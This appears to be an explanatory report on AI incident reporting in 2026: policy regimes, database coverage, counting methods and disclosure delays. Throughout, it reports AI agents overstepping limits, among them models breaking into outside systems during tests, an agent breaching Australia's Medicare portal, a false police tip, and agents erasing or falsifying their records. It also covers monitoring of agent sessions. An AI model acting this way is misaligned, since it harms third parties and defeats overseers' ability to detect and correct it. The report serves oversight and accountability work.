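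In May 2026, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguished two activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. NIST now plans to revise its general guide to computer incident handling. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, because a secure system can still cause harm.

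### The White House task force and the accord

On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The things companies should prevent include a model hacking into systems in unintended ways. The accord creates no legal requirements, and its four layers don't include a duty to report incidents to the government.

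Trump called the tech firms' accord to police their own AI development "morally binding", according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. The accord does at least set dates, as the companies agreed at the 3 December meeting to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Auditors may well find unreported incidents, but under the accord they would report them to the company's board.

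A separate body, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on how developers should report to government. Trump set it up in early October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, it agreed to develop "protocols and mechanisms" for developers to notify the government of breaches, hacks and other problems, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to make its recommendations.

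The task force has sent mixed signals on whether reporting will be compulsory. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, described a preference for voluntary standards. Later in October, the group told Axios that reporting was a national security duty rather than voluntary, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the report gave no way to check compliance and no penalty. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* says that Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory rules. Until the task force or Congress sets a penalty, a developer that ignores the instruction risks its relations with the White House but probably not a fine.

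A standard form with a required field for the event date would also resolve the conflict over when the visa applications were made. MeriTalk, citing *The New York Times*, dates them to between May and August 2026, while PJ Media dated most of them to 2025.

### Bills and a national hub

H.R. 9333, which Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced on 18 June 2026, would make NIST set up a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws. According to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, the programme would cover vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws, with common definitions and a national database. NIST could maintain the database itself or designate another organisation to run it, and could adapt an existing database, so an established hub might gain an official role.

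H.R. 9333 would suit a researcher who finds, before any data has leaked, that a model can leak it. But because reporting would be voluntary, a developer could still keep an embarrassing breach to itself.

H.R. 9477, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a week later, would require designated developers to report. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* puts the maximum penalty at $2 million per violation, with each further day counted as a separate violation. A report 30 days late could therefore bring up to $60 million in penalties, a far stronger incentive than California's $1 million.

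The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a national AI incident reporting hub that would start with the OECD's definitions of incidents and hazards and record situations likely to cause harm as well as confirmed harm. One practical benefit is that people would have a single place to send reports. Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and passes each to the right agency. AI has nothing similar. OpenAI sent its notice about the Medicare portal to a general public inbox, and Transluce's researchers had to contact the American and Canadian governments separately.

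Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, also thinks Congress could create a reporting regime, but for a more ordinary reason than most. Thallam attributes the recent failures to badly built test environments, which cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented. If so, reports would help quickly, because other companies could check their own environments for the same mistakes.

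### GovAI's recommendations and the objections to them

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an 18 September policy brief by Zaheed Kara, published by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations to governments in the United States and the EU. It recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use. With the second change, SB 53 would have covered the Hugging Face breach, provided that lawmakers had also dropped the requirement of death, injury or catastrophe.

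Three of the recommendations concern evidence. Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses would require an independent investigation. Developers would have to make their agents easier to identify, which might have let Hugging Face identify its attacker several days sooner and established who was behind the attempts on Library and Archives Canada. The law would also specify which data developers must keep. This matters because some agents erase or falsify records, and investigators can't obtain logs that a company has already deleted.

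Kara also recommends testing safe harbours, which are legal promises that limit how the authorities may use an early and candid report against the company that made it. Developers would also have to plan how to fix each failure, officials would check that they had fixed it, and other companies would learn the lessons. In May, Google's model hacked three companies during tests that Irregular ran. If anyone had been required to share what went wrong, Anthropic and Meta might have reviewed their own arrangements with Irregular sooner.

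Cost is one objection. The Hugging Face investigators used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, on top of weeks of skilled work. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, that is less than 0.1% of annual revenue, so cost is a weak reason to refuse an investigation of a serious breach, but a better reason not to demand one for every near miss. Keeping copies of model weights, test environments and logs also costs money, and it can conflict with promises to delete personal data. If the reporting threshold is too low, officials can receive so many reports that they miss the important ones. Singer and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the early decisions that will shape California's system for years.

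Fear of lawsuits is harder to answer. The National Law Review predicts that the federal definitions will turn up in contracts, insurance questionnaires and demands for evidence in court, and it advises companies to consider having lawyers direct investigations so that the results stay privileged. Reports written that way are likely to be less candid. California's complaint against OpenAI already relies partly on the company's own statements. To address this, H.R. 9477 would shield reports from the public while letting the Commerce Department use them for enforcement, which would reassure a company worried about private lawsuits but not one worried about fines.

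Leaving the rules vague to spare companies trouble can also make it easier for them to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim recount that when US rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects car manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave misleading answers and disputed that the problems concerned safety. One later recalled its vehicles over the faults it had disputed. AI developers would have at least as much room to argue over whether an agent's action was "significant", so a list of examples in the law may be more useful than a broad definition.

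### What an outside hub can link to

Official channels had published very little by December 2026. In May, the reporting page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) had a confidential portal and an explanation of the law, but no incident reports. The European Commission would not say when it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki. The milestones that the White House announced on 3 December all concerned companies' internal controls and audits.

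An outside hub can use mostly the material surrounding these channels. For the Hugging Face breach, it could link to Snow's testimony of 10 August, the attorney general's complaint of 16 November and the safety framework that OpenAI must publish under SB 53. It could also record which authorities received a notice and which had no right to one. That record would have shown that the breach was reportable to the EU but not to California.

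Governments could make it much easier to link their reports to public incidents without revealing any secrets. An office could assign each report a number and publish only that number, the date of the event, the date the report arrived and whether the case was still open. Editors at AIID could then attach the number to an existing incident when its details became public. If a number matched no public event, people would know that something had happened which they had not yet heard about.

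## Which events get recorded and how many are missed

If an official report number matched no public event, it would reveal one missing incident. Nobody knows how many others are missing, and hubs disagree about how to find them. Some collect broadly and sort the results later, while others accept only events that meet a definition precise enough for two people to apply it the same way.

Frase and Dixon, in *AI Incident Collection*, illustrate the choice with American banking. A 1970 law made banks file a report on any transaction of more than $10,000. The rule was easy to apply and the reports were easy to analyse, but criminals found ways to move money without triggering a report. A later amendment added the Suspicious Activity Report, which has free-text fields and categories that officials update as new schemes appear. These reports are messier but much better at catching new kinds of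 crime.

The number of incidents a database lists can depend heavily on its scope. AIAAIC accepts controversies as well as incidents, and on 5 May 2024 it had 905 entries to AIID's 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). The gap was much wider when Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched two databases in August 2024 for harm to workers. The OECD's monitor listed 600 American incidents since January 2023 that affected workers. AIID had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents, from all years, for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", read the results and kept 57.

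Part of the gap exists because the OECD's count includes speculative harms, which Ledford left out of the AIID set. The OECD's software had marked 35% of its 600 incidents as future threats. Without those, the OECD's figure falls to about 390, still nearly seven times AIID's. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from duplicate entries and a looser definition of what affects a worker. Neither figure measures how many American workers AI has harmed.

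### Six filters between an event and a database

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that an event must pass to enter a public database. McGregor, AIID's director, is one of the co-authors. Cases from 2026 show how an event can stall at each filter:

1. *Detection.* Someone has to be able to notice the harm. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police.
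2. *Attribution.* Someone has to recognise the harm as a failure of AI. The moderator of the German wiki cleared the agents' posts as apparent spam.
3. *Recording.* A record has to exist and survive. Some of the agents that Asymmetric Security traced had used methods that erased records.
4. *Disclosure.* The record has to reach someone who reports it. OpenAI's staff apparently saw the wiki in June, but the public heard of it in September, from outsiders.
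5. *Capture.* The database has to pick up the report. In the first half of 2026, AIID had received 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932. Most contributors simply submit articles they happen to read.
6. *Scope.* The report has to fit the database's definition. AIID's editors exclude data leaks caused by ordinary security faults.

Losses compound from one filter to the next. If 60% of the events that reach each of the six filters pass it, a database would record 0.6⁶ of all events, or about 47 in every 1,000. Raising the pass rate of any one filter to 90% would increase that to about 70 in every 1,000. To record half of all events, a database would need a pass rate of about 89% at every filter.

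A hub has direct control over only the last two filters. If each of the four earlier filters passes 60% of the events that reach it, a database that captured every public report and rejected none would still hold only 13% of events (0.6⁴). Broadening a hub's scope can therefore add only events that someone has already detected, recognised, recorded and disclosed.

The 60% figure is invented, and real pass rates surely differ by kind of event. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the biases multiply. If one kind of event passes each of the six filters 90% of the time and another passes each one 30% of the time, the first is 3⁶, or 729, times as likely to reach the database.

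### Harms that databases over-record and under-record

Databases are most likely to record sudden, dramatic and new harms that obviously involve AI and happen to English-speaking people with the means to complain. Mengesha and colleagues give two examples, a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral and a fatal self-driving crash that a regulator investigates. As an example of a harm likely to go unrecorded, they imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

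News-based collection also favours large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for AI systems that secretly pursue aims their users did not set, argues that technical failures without deaths seldom make the news. This claim was more plausible before the Hugging Face breach, when few reporters were looking for such behaviour, but it probably still holds for the many small cases without a famous victim.

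Press attention also changes over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI brings more reports to AIID, while familiar kinds of failure attract less coverage. The paper's best guess is that under-reporting heavily outweighs the effect of public interest. A drop in entries about invented court citations, for example, could mean that lawyers were filing fewer of them or that reporters were covering them less.

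Developers also favour novelty on their own pages. OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). This suits researchers, but it makes repeats of known failures among the least likely events to appear.

Fear of lawsuits can also keep companies from recording events as incidents. McGregor points to a March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting on the outcome. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information under names that carry less legal risk.

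### Estimating the missing events from two lists

Researchers can compare two incomplete lists to roughly estimate how many events both miss. Ecologists developed the method to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and count the tagged animals in a second catch. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains how researchers apply the method to disease, using lists of patients in place of catches.

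Take two invented databases, A with 60 incidents and B with 40, of which 20 appear in both. Database A therefore has half of B's entries. If B's entries are a fair sample of all events, A should have half of all events too, which makes 120:

total = (entries in A × entries in B) ÷ entries in both = (60 × 40) ÷ 20 = 120

Together the databases hold 60 + 40 − 20 = 80 different events. The other 40, a third of the total, are in neither.

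Capture-recapture can reveal large gaps in reporting. Health officials in Italy's Marches region collected phone reports of sudden limb weakness in children, a possible sign of polio. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* compared those reports with hospital discharge records and estimated that the phone system had caught about 14% of cases. The comparison was useful because hospitals keep discharge records whether or not anyone phones in a report.

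AIID and the OECD's monitor lack that independence, since both rely mainly on the news. Suppose there were 240 events and newspapers covered half of them. The two invented databases would draw all their entries from those 120 events, and could have 20 in common by chance. The formula would still give 120, but that is only the number of events the newspapers covered. Two thirds of all events would be in neither database, twice the share that the estimate implies. If both databases were also more likely to include the biggest stories, they might have 30 entries in common. The estimate would then drop to 80, with only ten events apparently missing.

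Epidemiologists face the same problem because doctors are more likely to report severe cases, so those cases tend to appear on several lists. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that this dependence between lists makes the estimated total too low and the reporting look more complete than it is. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists, because checking whether two lists depend on each other requires a third. For AI incidents, the third list would have to come from a source other than the news, such as insurance claims or developers' internal records.

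Missed matches push the estimate the other way. Overlooking five of the 20 events shared by the invented databases would raise the estimate from 120 to 160. This is a serious risk with the real databases. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit filed months after an accident can become a new entry. Researchers would have to merge such duplicates and apply one definition to both databases before they could rely on the overlap. Kumar and colleagues declined to estimate how much their agent registry misses, because their sources overlap and they did not sample them at random.

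### Near misses and events during tests

Hubs also differ on whether they record events that did no harm. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, while the EU's rules on serious incidents leave them out.

The main argument for including near misses is that they can give early warning. If a shared record had described the unauthorised behaviour that OpenAI's staff saw weeks before the Hugging Face breach, other developers might have checked their own test environments sooner. The record might also have made no difference, since OpenAI had the warning and the breach still happened.

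Near misses also show which safeguards work. Kumar and colleagues note that sources rarely report controls that work, so a collection of harms mostly describes controls that failed. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) argues that if a company logs the failures it catches before they take effect, analysts can separate how often a system fails from how often a failure causes harm. Without that log, they can't tell whether harm fell because the model improved or because supervision did.

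The volume of reports could be enormous, however. According to AI News, OpenAI's internal monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions by AI agents in about five months. It raised roughly 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. That is about two thirds as many as all the incidents AIID had recorded by the first half of 2026, from one company's use of one kind of agent. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests of the monitor. Even Frase and Dixon, who favour collecting data on frequent small problems, would not want a report each time a robot vacuum cleaner got stuck on the stairs.

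A public count of near misses could also discourage companies from looking for them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. If each violation counted publicly against a company, the easiest way to improve its record would be to search less.

Aviation has dealt with both problems by keeping reports confidential and not using them to measure how often incidents happen. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) notes that people in the industry can report in confidence, with identifying details removed. According to Kumar and colleagues, NASA's voluntary system merges several accounts of one event into a single incident, and NASA states that its reports can't show how often such events happen or establish a stable trend.

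*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that health care also has formal systems for accidents and near misses. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* finds that the equivalents for health-care AI are less standardised than aviation's. Neither paper measures how many accidents the near-miss reports prevented, so the case for copying these systems rests more on long practice than on a measured effect.

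The objections apply most strongly to giving every near miss its own public entry. A hub could accept near misses in confidence, publish the instructive ones and leave them all out of its count of harms. OpenAI's framework, which covers development and testing as well as public use, already allows for publishing cases that harmed nobody and fit no pattern, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026).

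A workable rule for tests would be to record an event when the model's actions reach something outside the test. A hub would then record a model hacking another company's server, but not a practice server that the testers had asked it to hack. A hub that excluded all tests would have missed many of the year's best-known incidents.

### What counts as one event

The share of events a database misses also depends on what it counts as one event. Sidhu and colleagues list how to treat repeated failures as one of the field's unsolved problems.

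Mengesha and colleagues show how much the choice of unit matters. They asked how many conversations in 2025 involved a chatbot encouraging suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failing to discourage them, when a user in the United States had sought support. The table shows the same problem counted in three different units.

| Unit | Figure for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Database entry | 77 in the OECD's monitor; 12 in AIID |
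| Individual person's case | 3 in the OECD's monitor, after removing duplicates and general articles; 6 in AIID |
| Conversation | About 4 million (estimate) |

The OECD's 77 entries amount to three distinct cases because many of them cover the same events or lawsuits, or discuss the problem in general. AIID's 12 entries represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all of which come from two entries. One covers OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covers an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

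The 4 million figure is based on OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to their estimate of American chatbot users and multiplied the result by the proportion of poor replies, which they put at about 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of the year. The estimate is rough because it treats every chatbot as if it were ChatGPT and may count a long conversation more than once. It also counts poor replies rather than injuries. But even the top of AIID's range is less than 3% of the estimate, and the researchers conclude that surveys and companies' data suit this kind of harm better than individual incident reports.

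A coroner would want the individual cases, and an engineer training the next model would want the conversations. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that analysts write out the question before counting, stating who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. Writing this out lets analysts see the reason for any disagreement between them.

A database can help by recording the size of each event separately from the event. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) records each incident at sea once, along with the number of deaths, so that it can estimate the total number of incidents and of deaths. AI hubs rarely have such a clear measure of size. One of OpenAI's six September reports covers a behaviour that its monitors found in 2.15% of the summaries they checked from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, according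 to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. Another describes a model that uploaded a single file of lakes. Simply counting the reports gives both the same weight.

Databases also need a rule for events that develop in stages. Kumar and colleagues record a software flaw separately from a later attack that exploits it only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question of whether anyone was harmed.

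### Comparing a hub with a complete record

The best way to measure coverage is to compare a hub with a list that does not depend on the news. Such a list exists for self-driving vehicles, because American regulators require companies to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. A researcher could look up each one in AIID and the OECD's monitor and calculate the share that appears. The researcher would need to separate the results by severity, because most of the crashes damaged only property and would have interested few journalists, and to account for crashes with more than one report.

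For AI agents, the equivalent list would have to come from a developer's logs. An outside auditor could choose one company and a past period, and list every event in the logs that meets the hub's definition. The auditor would then check which of these events the hub holds and note which filter stopped each missing one.

The auditor could not read tens of millions of sessions, so they might read every alert and a random sample of the rest. Even if 3,000 sampled sessions contained no qualifying event, the rate among all unflagged sessions could plausibly be as high as one in 1,000, or 10,000 events in ten million sessions.

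Public databases usually lack details such as an agent's written reasoning, so Ezell and colleagues want developers to log what each agent did and keep documentation of the system and its tools. Automated alerts alone would miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

An audit of this kind would show whether broader definitions are worth their drawbacks. If hubs had seen most of the missing events and rejected them, they should widen their definitions. If companies had known about the events and not reported them, wider definitions would recover few of them, and the anonymous channel that Turri proposes for engineers who fear reprisals would be a better remedy.

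## How fast to publish, and what checking costs

Even an event that passes all these filters can reach a hub months after it happened. Some hubs publish what they have and correct it later, while others check first. Publishing early lets others look for the same problem in their own systems, but checking first makes them less likely to look for the wrong one. In 2026, however, much of the delay came before anyone had a report to publish or check.

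### Five clocks

Hoefer sees at least three different clocks in the case of the false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police. A full account needs five dates: when the event happened, when the developer detected it, when those affected heard, when other officials heard, and when the public did. The table gives these dates, in days from the event, for the false tip and for the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The Medicare dates are in Australian time, so the breach falls on 19 June, not 18 June.

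| Clock (2026) | False tip to Philadelphia police | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July | 19 June |
| Detection by the developer | 28 September (day 72) | By 12 August (day 54) |
| Notice to those affected | 7 October (day 81) | 10 September (day 83) |
| Notice to other officials | White House, date unclear | Australia's cyber intelligence agency, 15 September (day 88); prime minister's office, 19 September (day 92) |
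| Publication | By 9 October (day 83) | 24 September (day 97) |

In Philadelphia, Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but allowed it to fill in forms. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the company stopped the automated test once it found the tip. It told the police nine days later, and they announced the episode shortly before Anthropic published its own report. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the department calling the delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable". Of the 81 days before the police heard, 72 passed before Anthropic found the tip. The nine-day delay in reporting it did no damage because the tip had gone to spam. The delay would have mattered if a detective had been following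 up the tip, and Anthropic needed very little checking to tell the police which tip to ignore.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Medicare case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

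That month of checking left the agency unable to close a weakness it didn't know about or to look for other intruders who might have used it. It did not need OpenAI's finished investigation to do either, so OpenAI could have sent a two-line warning in August and kept checking.

The Australian government then added two weeks of delay. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September in an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that a minister admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. OpenAI had offered a briefing in the email, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on *The Guardian*, says the agency didn't contact the company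 for details until 22 September.

OpenAI also published its first six misalignment reports during those two weeks, without mentioning Medicare. Tom's Hardware suggests that the case was on the company's track for larger investigations, which calls for an initial notice as soon as possible.

### What Manifold's ledger shows about delay

Manifold Security, an AI security company, has collected dates for many more cases. On 30 October its ledger held 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The incidents ran from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time to publication was 70 days from an agent's first action and 20 days from discovery.

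The gap between the two medians suggests that the longest wait usually comes before the developer knows about the incident, though the medians can't simply be subtracted because different incidents may be in the middle of each list. Philadelphia fits this pattern, with 11 days from discovery to publication. Medicare took 43 days, more than twice the median.

Manifold also found longer lags for events that security controls had caught, which seems backwards because a working control should reveal an event sooner. One possible reason is that a victim or stranger who notices an event can publish it at any moment, which pushes the developer to publish quickly, while a company that caught the event itself can choose when to publish.

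Readers usually did not get a full account in return for the wait. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version of the agent. Companies may have found out more than they published, so these figures are a poor measure of how much checking they did.

The true median lag is probably longer than 70 days, because a ledger of published incidents leaves out every event that is not yet public. If ten events happen on the same day and become public after 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 120, 160, 200, 300 and 400 days, their median lag is 100 days. But a ledger compiled 100 days after the events would include only the first five, which have a median lag of 40 days.

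For the same reason, recent months always appear to have had few incidents. Thirty days after those ten events, only two would be public. An event on 1 September with a 70-day lag would have become public on 10 November, so it would still have been missing from Manifold's ledger on 30 October.

For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system during a cybersecurity test in January 2026. Anthropic discovered the break-in in August and disclosed it in September, adding it to the three it had announced in July. Any count of January's incidents made before the disclosure did not include it.

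The claim that the gap between event and disclosure is widening has much less support, because it rests on three incidents from 2025. The median of three incidents is the lag of the middle one, and even if they were a random sample, there would be a one in four chance that all three fell on the same side of the true median. The searches of old transcripts that companies began in summer 2026 complicate the comparison further. Each old event they find adds a long lag to the data, even though it means that a company has started to look. A fairer test would include far more incidents from 2025 and give events from each period the same time to surface, for instance by comparing only those published within 90 days.

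### What haste costs

Anthropic's disclosure of its three break-ins is a good test of publishing early. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, with a promise to update it if any details changed. The most important detail, the explanation of the cause, did change. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company at first blamed a badly configured test that led its models to believe the internet was simulated. In September it wrote that the models had leaned towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they tended to press on with a task even when this could cause harm.

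The difference matters to other developers because they can fix a misconfigured test in an afternoon but may have to retrain a reckless model. For several weeks, readers had the more reassuring explanation. Anthropic mistakenly trusted the models' written reasoning as a guide to what they believed, and conceded that it should not have made "such strong claims" on that basis.

Holding back the whole report until September would have been worse, because other companies would have lost several weeks in which to search their own records, as Anthropic had urged them to do. The break-ins were never in doubt, so Anthropic could have announced them in July and described the cause as unknown.

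An early report can avoid wrong attribution by leaving out the attacker's name. Hugging Face announced its break-in without naming an attacker, and OpenAI identified itself five days later. If Hugging Face had guessed wrongly, it could have corrected its own page but not every news story and database entry that repeated the name.

Wrong dates also spread. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), published on the day the Medicare breach became public, dates the breach to 18 July, a month too late. The story also quotes a minister as saying the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until a briefing two days earlier. An editor who relied on this story would understate the delay before OpenAI's notice by a month. Software that matches reports partly by date might create a second entry for a July breach that never happened.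 The OECD's monitor has already split the wiki incident into several entries with different starting dates.

The most dangerous error is to publish technical details before the system's owner has fixed the flaw. *Security Stagflation*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, cites a Google estimate that attackers now begin exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before a fix is available. Publishing the details early would add to the number of attackers. But the estimate also means that secrecy gives the owner little protection, because somebody may already be using the flaw. The owner should therefore hear about the flaw at once, and the public account can leave out how the agent got in. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that disclosing a problem may mean contacting the people who use the software before telling the public.

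### What checking costs

Finding an incident can take more work than describing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the search behind the September report. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for closer review. Anthropic then used its own models, and tools for studying their internal workings, to establish what had happened. At one minute per flagged transcript, one person would need about 77 working years to read them all.

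Anthropic's first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but left out a separate batch that contained the January break-in, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Staff found the batch only while compiling material for METR, so preparing records for an outsider may be a useful check in itself.

Legal reporting duties begin only when a company discovers an incident, as The Next Web points out. A company that never searches its transcripts therefore saves the cost of searching and may never have anything to report.

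There are also many possible cases to check. In late September the progressive news site Common Dreams relayed an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that researchers, Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. OpenAI said its review would take months because it had to assess each case.

No public database could handle that many cases at its present pace. Atherton reports that AIID added 148 incident IDs from May to July 2026, or about 49 a month. At that rate, adding 10,000 incidents would take almost 17 years. Many of the cases under investigation would probably not qualify, and editors could group others, but adding even 1,000 would take about 20 months.

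A much smaller increase would also cause delays. If 70 qualifying incidents arrived each month and the editors kept adding 49, the backlog would grow by 21 a month, or about 250 a year. After a year, an incident placed at the back of the queue would wait about five months for its number.

The 70 is only an illustration, and AIID's output is not fixed. Its incident numbers rose from 1618 at the end of July to 1828 by mid-November, about 60 a month. The editors also do not spend all their time on a queue. At least 15 of the 148 entries came from Atherton's search of the press in Kosovo, and many others concern older events, including an investment scam that AIID dates to January 2020. The editors can postpone this work when current reports pile up, but then they miss incidents that the international press overlooks.

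Money limits the editors too. In his January 2026 appeal, McGregor describes years of work on a tight budget. Hosting costs jumped in December 2025, when traffic exceeded what AIID's servers could handle for free. In November alone, users transferred enough data to download the whole database nearly 80,000 times. He is asking for money to add and label incidents, pay for hosting, develop better methods, maintain the software, and fund new projects such as automated pipelines.

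McGregor sets no overall target. He thinks philanthropic grants suit new projects better than upkeep, so he is seeking continuing support from companies that help others with risk and compliance. A one-year trial would offer a limited number of them early access to incident data, among other benefits. This could pay for more editing, but if sponsors saw new entries before the public did, each entry would have two release dates.

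### Two warnings from computer security

Computer security has already had both a backlog and a funding scare. NIST runs the US National Vulnerability Database, whose analysts take flaws from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list and add information such as a severity score and the products affected. In February 2024 NIST sharply cut back this work, citing the growing number of flaws and a change in support from other agencies. New flaws still received CVE numbers, but by May most of them had no analysis. Security teams that relied on the scores to decide what to fix first had to look for them elsewhere.

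NIST hired a contractor and aimed to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024, but missed the date. In March 2025 it announced that its analysts were back to roughly their old pace, yet the backlog was still growing because submissions had risen by 32% in 2024. A hub that falls behind while submissions are rising therefore needs more than its old capacity to catch up.

On 15 April 2025 MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE programme for the US government, warned that its contract would expire the next day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency extended it at the last moment, for 11 months. A lapse would have threatened the supply of new CVE numbers. AIID would be less exposed in one respect, since anyone can download its complete collection and keep the old records available. But nobody else would automatically have the authority to issue new incident numbers.

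AI has since made the checking problem worse, because AI tools multiply the reports while the number of people who can check them stays about the same. CIS blames backlogs for the closure of two flaw-reporting schemes, run by the open-source project cURL and the security company HackerOne. The security company VulnCheck found a similar bottleneck in Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws. Of 23,019 possible flaws, only 1,596, or 7%, had reached the people who maintain the software. Ten undisclosed findings had passed Anthropic's own 90-day limit.

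### Ways to publish sooner

The obvious way to handle a queue is to triage by severity, and Anthropic's review left the milder cases until last, according to PJ Media. This was sensible, but it may help to explain why Anthropic did not find the false tip, which the Philadelphia police did not regard as minor, until late September. Severity is hard to judge before anyone has checked the facts, and even experts who read the same reports often disagree about it. Editors could start with simpler questions: whether the danger is continuing, whether an outside party is affected, and whether that party knows. A case would go first if the answer to either of the first two is yes and the answer to the third is no.

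A hub can publish before it has finished checking by using *provisional entries*, which it labels as incomplete. Each entry should separate what the sources establish from what remains unknown. For the Hugging Face breach, an entry on 16 July could have recorded the victim and the stolen data and marked the operator as unknown. The National Vulnerability Database's backlog shows why incomplete entries are useful, since flaws without any analysis still had identification numbers that people could use.

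Publishing provisional entries gets information to readers sooner, but it increases the total work because an editor has to handle each entry twice. Some entries will also stay provisional because no better evidence appears. A hub could set a review date for each provisional entry and mark it "unconfirmed" if nothing has changed by then. Corrections also need to reach people who copied the first version. Atherton warns that AIID may revise its titles. People using a downloaded copy can easily miss these revisions unless each record shows when it last changed.

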